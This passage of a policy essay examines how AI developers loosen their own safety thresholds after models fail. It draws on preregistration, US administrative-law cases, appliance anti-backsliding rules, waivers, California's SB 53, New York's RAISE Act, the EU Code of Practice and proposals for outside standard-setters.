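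A strict commitment to keep a safety standard is also risky, because it can lead a developer to dismiss a valid warning that the standard is wrong. The developer can reduce this risk by committing in advance to the kinds of evidence that would justify a change.

Scientists do something like this when they preregister a study. Before they see any results, they record in a public registry what they expect to find and how they will analyse the data. They can still depart from the plan, but readers can see when they do. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin looked at 55 large American trials of ways to prevent or treat heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. Of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, only two did.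 Better ordinary care may explain part of the drop, since it makes a new treatment harder to prove useful, but the drop is also what you'd expect if researchers had previously been picking their best-looking outcome.

A registry works only if someone enforces it, though. For *COMPare* (2019), Ben Goldacre and colleagues compared 67 trials published in five leading medical journals with their registered plans and found that 58 had discrepancies serious enough to need a correction.

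A developer could preregister its grounds for revising a standard. It might write that it will raise its 1% limit to 2% if an outside laboratory finds that fewer than five in 100 novices can follow a harmful answer, and lower it to 0.5% if more than 20 can. It should include grounds for tightening, or the list will only give it ways to loosen the limit. No list will cover everything, so the developer could add that any other change applies only to models it has not yet tested. The model that failed would then gain nothing from the change. If the old limit really was a mistake, users would have to wait longer for a good model, but the developer has to accept that delay if people are to trust its revisions.

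### What courts ask of a regulator that changes its mind

American regulators have to give reasons when they drop a rule, and a court can overturn the decision if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers v. State Farm* (1983). In 1977 the US government ordered carmakers to fit passive restraints, either airbags or automatic seatbelts, which protect people without their having to do anything. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) expected the rule to prevent about 12,000 deaths a year, and assumed that about 60% of new cars would have airbags.

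By 1981 carmakers were planning automatic belts for 99% of their cars, but people could unhook most of these belts and leave them unhooked. NHTSA decided that the rule might save few lives for its cost of about $1 billion, and withdrew it before it took effect.

NHTSA had found a real fault in its rule, which carmakers could get around by fitting detachable belts. But the Supreme Court unanimously held that NHTSA had ignored the obvious fix, which was to require airbags, without explaining why. Five of the nine judges also thought it had dismissed the belts too quickly. An automatic belt stays fastened unless someone unhooks it, so people who don't bother to fasten an ordinary belt would be more likely to wear one. The Court sent the decision back to NHTSA to be better justified, rather than ordering it to keep the rule. Congress eventually made airbags compulsory.

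In *FCC v. Fox* (2009), the Supreme Court returned to the question of how fully a regulator must explain a change in policy. The Federal Communications Commission had begun to treat even a single swear word on television as possible grounds for a penalty. By five votes to four, the judges held that a regulator must admit that it is changing its policy, have good reasons for the new one and believe that it is an improvement, but needn't prove that it is better than the old one. The regulator must explain more fully if the new policy contradicts its earlier findings of fact, or if people have relied on the old one.

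Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, wanted the regulator to explain why it had changed its policy, as well as why the new policy was acceptable. For a developer whose models keep failing, this is a better test than asking only whether the new standard is acceptable. A 3% limit might be defensible if the developer were setting a limit for the first time, but that doesn't explain why it moved to 3% the week after a model scored 2.8%.

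These duties apply to government agencies, not private companies, but anyone can ask a company the same questions. xAI, for example, has not explained why it dropped its honesty limit instead of setting a new one for the regraded test. However, judges examine the quality of the reasoning, and an organisation with good lawyers can write a convincing account of a decision it made for other reasons.

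### Rules that can only get stricter

Congress went further with household appliances, and since 1987 has let the Department of Energy tighten efficiency standards but not loosen them. In January 2001, the department required new central air conditioners to be 30% more efficient than the existing minimum. In 2002, under a new president, it lowered the requirement to 20%. A federal appeals court struck down the weaker standard in 2004, and the stricter one took effect in 2006. An anti-backsliding rule bars a weaker standard whatever the reasons for it, so the judges didn't have to decide whether the department's reasons were good.

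That is also its main defect, since a mistake becomes permanent unless Congress steps in. Less obviously, such a rule can make the first standard weaker. Suppose a regulator thinks a strict limit and a loose one are equally likely to be right, and will learn which within two years. A limit that is too strict costs the public 1 for each year it lasts, and one that is too loose costs 4. Over 20 years, the average costs are:

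| | Regulator can revise either way | Regulator can only tighten |
|---|---|---|
| Start strict | 1 | 10 |
| Start loose | 4 | 4 |

A regulator should start with a strict limit if it is free to correct that limit later. If it can never loosen the limit, it should start with a loose one to avoid the risk of keeping a needlessly strict limit for 20 years, though the public then has less protection while the regulator learns.

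The figures in the table are for a regulator that corrects only real mistakes. If lobbyists could persuade it to loosen a sound limit after those two years, the public would lose 4 a year for the remaining 18. With these numbers, the ban on loosening is worth having once the chance of this happening exceeds about one in 12. The case for such an anti-backsliding rule therefore depends on how far people trust whoever revises the limits, and it is strongest when a company revises its own.

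Regulators can also get around such a rule by redefining the product. In 2020 the Department of Energy created a separate class for dishwashers with a normal cycle of an hour or less, with no limit on energy or water use. The department reversed this in 2022, but in 2024 another appeals court found the reversal arbitrary, partly because the department had not properly considered alternatives such as setting limits for the new class. The duty from the airbag case can therefore protect a loosened standard from being reversed, just as it can protect a tightened one.

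A new test may also make the same number harder or easier to reach. Under appliance law, when the department changes a test in a way that shifts the results, it retests products that only just met the old standard and makes their average the new standard. xAI could have done this with Grok 4.1, which only just passed with a dishonesty rate of 49%. If that model had scored 4% on the regraded questions, the new limit would have been about 4%.

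### Waivers that expire

A waiver lets a particular product break a rule for a limited time while the rule stays in force for everything else. In 2020 NHTSA allowed Nuro to put up to 5,000 small driverless delivery vehicles on the road over two years without the mirrors and windscreen that the rules required. The vehicles carried no people, so nobody inside needed to see out. Nuro had to report on how the vehicles performed.

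xAI could have given Grok Code Fast 1 an open exception of this kind, with a date for it to end. The danger is routine renewal. NASA's waivers for the shuttle's damaged O-rings left the requirement intact on paper through every launch up to Challenger's last. If a waiver ends automatically and somebody outside the project has to approve the next one, people at least have to decide again each time. After several renewals, they should ask whether the standard still exists.

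### What the new AI laws let developers weaken

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies its main duties to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish and comply with a framework that describes, among other things, their thresholds, safeguards and security. If they make a material change to the framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

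The law doesn't set a minimum level for any threshold or specify what makes a justification good enough, so a developer can weaken any threshold it chooses. It may not have to explain the change beforehand. Suppose a model fails on 1 June, the developer loosens the threshold on 2 June, and it releases the model on 3 June. The developer would have to publish a summary of its risk assessment with the release, but could apparently wait until July to publish its reasons for changing the threshold. It can't lawfully leave the strict version on its website while following a looser one.

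Only the state's Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. Late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing that September. Gallagher points out that $1 million is very little to companies of this size. At the yearly revenue of nearly $20 billion that she cites for Anthropic, it is about 26 minutes' income. The law also protects employees who work on these risks from retaliation if they report a violation. It has had little testing in court. The Midas Project's complaint over Astra is still an allegation, and it can lead to a penalty only if the Attorney General takes it up.

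New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version in March 2026. The amended text, in New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's 30-day rule almost word for word. It also creates a developer-funded office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules on reporting and publication. The office could perhaps ask for more detail about a change without a new law.

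Lawmakers dropped a stronger check from New York's RAISE Act before finalizing it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes a yearly audit by an independent third party, with a published report. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final act has no such audit. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their earlier level, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

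The European Union asks for more. Its AI Act sets legal duties for developers of the most advanced models, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to meet them. Under the Code's safety chapter, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer that updates its framework must add a changelog explaining how and why it changed, and give the EU's AI Office the full text within five business days. The developer must also review whether the framework is still adequate and list any times it failed to follow the framework. It must do this at least once a year, and sooner after a serious incident or a near miss that suggests the risk is too high.

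The Code also contains a rule that neither state has. A developer may go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, it must add safeguards, restrict the model or withhold it, and then assess the risks again. The developer writes its own test of acceptability, within limits. The risk tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached, and the developer must leave a safety margin and justify the whole scheme. Much as in preregistration, it must also state in advance the foreseeable conditions in which its case for going ahead would no longer hold.

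| | California | New York, from January 2027 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a developer changes its framework | Publishes the change and a justification within 30 days | Same | Writes a changelog with reasons; gives the AI Office the full text within five business days |
| Can it loosen a threshold? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it can still justify the risk as acceptable |
| Who can act against it | Attorney General | Attorney General, with a new office overseeing the law | European Commission, through its AI Office |
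| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the AI Act |

For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum European fine is $600 million. But a developer can choose another way to comply with the Act, and the Code, as reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, states that following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could not demand information, inspect models or order recalls until 2 August 2026, so there has been little time to see how strictly the Commission will interpret words like "acceptable".

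xAI's current framework shows how much depends on that reading. It borrows the Code's vocabulary and promises to "review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category", but xAI doesn't define the tiers in the document or include a changelog. The company may have given the AI Office a fuller version, since the Code lets developers publish summaries, and it could have published its reasons for the change elsewhere.

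### Two documents, one of them binding

A law that makes companies follow their own frameworks also gives them a reason to promise less. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Gallagher objects that the binding document has much less substance than the voluntary one. In her account, it defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, so an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had complied with it.

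Anthropic had given its reasons in December 2025, before that criticism appeared. It wrote that the voluntary policy sets out what it thinks best practice should be, even where that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" the law. This reasoning has some merit, because if every ambitious promise exposed a company to a lawsuit, its lawyers would advise it to make fewer. Anthropic also wrote that, thanks to the law, developers' transparency practices "can't be abandoned quietly later". That is true of publishing a framework, but two months later the law didn't stop Anthropic from withdrawing its promise to pause, because the promise was in the voluntary document.

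The binding document covers hacking and radiological and nuclear weapons, which Anthropic removed from the voluntary policy in February 2026. OpenAI has a similar pair of documents, and its Frontier Governance Framework covers harmful manipulation, among other risks (OpenAI, 2026). To know what either company has promised, readers therefore have to read both of its documents and keep track of which promises are enforceable.

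The law may still cover the voluntary documents to some extent, because SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. Even if breaking a voluntary promise carries no penalty, a company could face one for falsely claiming to have kept it, unless it made the claim reasonably and in good faith.

### Who else could set the standard?

Gallagher's preferred model is accounting. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private non-profit body of specialists, writes the accounting rules for American companies under the supervision of a federal regulator, and independent auditors check that companies follow them. An AI board could work the same way, and a developer that thought a threshold was mistaken would have to convince the board.

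The accounting board's history suggests that this would help without removing the pressure. In 1993 the board proposed that companies count the stock options they gave to executives as an expense, which would have lowered their reported profits. Companies protested, the Senate voted 88 to 9 to urge the board to back down, and the board did. It imposed the rule in 2004, after a series of accounting scandals. The companies delayed the standard by about a decade, but they had to do it in public and couldn't rewrite the standard themselves.

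Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed that private regulators compete to oversee AI developers. The government would decide what outcomes it wanted and license the regulators to work out how to achieve them. Each developer would have to submit to one regulator. Competition should encourage regulators to find cheaper and better tests. It could also encourage them to be lenient, since developers choose and pay them, so the government would have to revoke the licences of regulators that allowed too much harm.

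That works best for common harms. If fraud doubles among one regulator's clients, the government will notice. But catastrophes are too rare for this. Even if a regulator oversaw ten developers for five years without a disaster, each developer could still have a yearly risk of up to 6%, by the rule of three. The government would therefore still have to judge the regulator's methods, which it had hoped to avoid.

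External review changes less, because the developer keeps its own standard and outsiders check how it has applied it. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy required such a review of a Risk Report only if the model was extremely capable and the company had cut a significant amount from the published text. Anthropic argued that no well-established organisations yet existed to do more. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could help create such organisations by promising to use them. A new institute, AVERI, has begun to build methods for this kind of review. Reviewers could catch a developer that misreported a result or misread its own rule, but if the standard were too weak, they would only confirm that the developer had met it.

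A board, a private regulator and a panel of reviewers can also be combined, as they are in accounting, where one body writes the standard and others check it. When systems fail repeatedly, the power to write the standard matters most. Reviewers could tell the public that a developer had loosened its limit after five failed models, but only an outside standard-setter could refuse to allow the change.

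### The case against writing the numbers into law

Dean Ball, a policy analyst whom Gallagher cites, thinks it would be a mistake for lawmakers to avoid these problems by setting the thresholds themselves. He argues that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to know what the best standards are, and he considers it a strength of SB 53 that it prescribes so little. Williams and Freund likewise warn the industry against settling too early on one approach. The Delaney clause illustrates the risk, since Congress wrote an absolute ban into law shortly before chemists learned to detect far smaller traces.

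The EU's AI Act presumes that a model is among the most advanced if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A handful of models exceeded that threshold when the Act passed. In July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter warned that hundreds of models could exceed it within a few years, though they had written the chapter for only about five to 15 companies. They asked the Commission to update the threshold and to review the Code on a regular schedule, such as every two years, with emergency changes only in very rare cases.

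Lawmakers have also found detailed rules hard to pass. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have introduced outside audits from 2028 and let a state body update the definition of covered models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, writing that any framework for regulating AI "needs to keep pace with the technology itself". *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington research institute CSIS, finds that the most demanding state proposals have failed, while laws that match what companies already do have passed.

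Ball's argument is a good reason not to put a figure like 1% in a statute, but a much weaker reason to let the company whose system is being tested choose the figure and change it afterwards. A law could leave the number to specialists and still set rules that wouldn't go out of date as models improve: every threshold must be measurable, a developer must give notice before a looser one takes effect, and somebody outside the company must approve the looser threshold.

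An outside body that approves changes to a standard would need capable staff, however. If it can't follow a developer's evidence, it will either approve whatever it receives or refuse changes that would correct a real mistake. The European chapter's drafters supported a call to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff, and complained that nobody there was responsible for tracking where the technology was heading.
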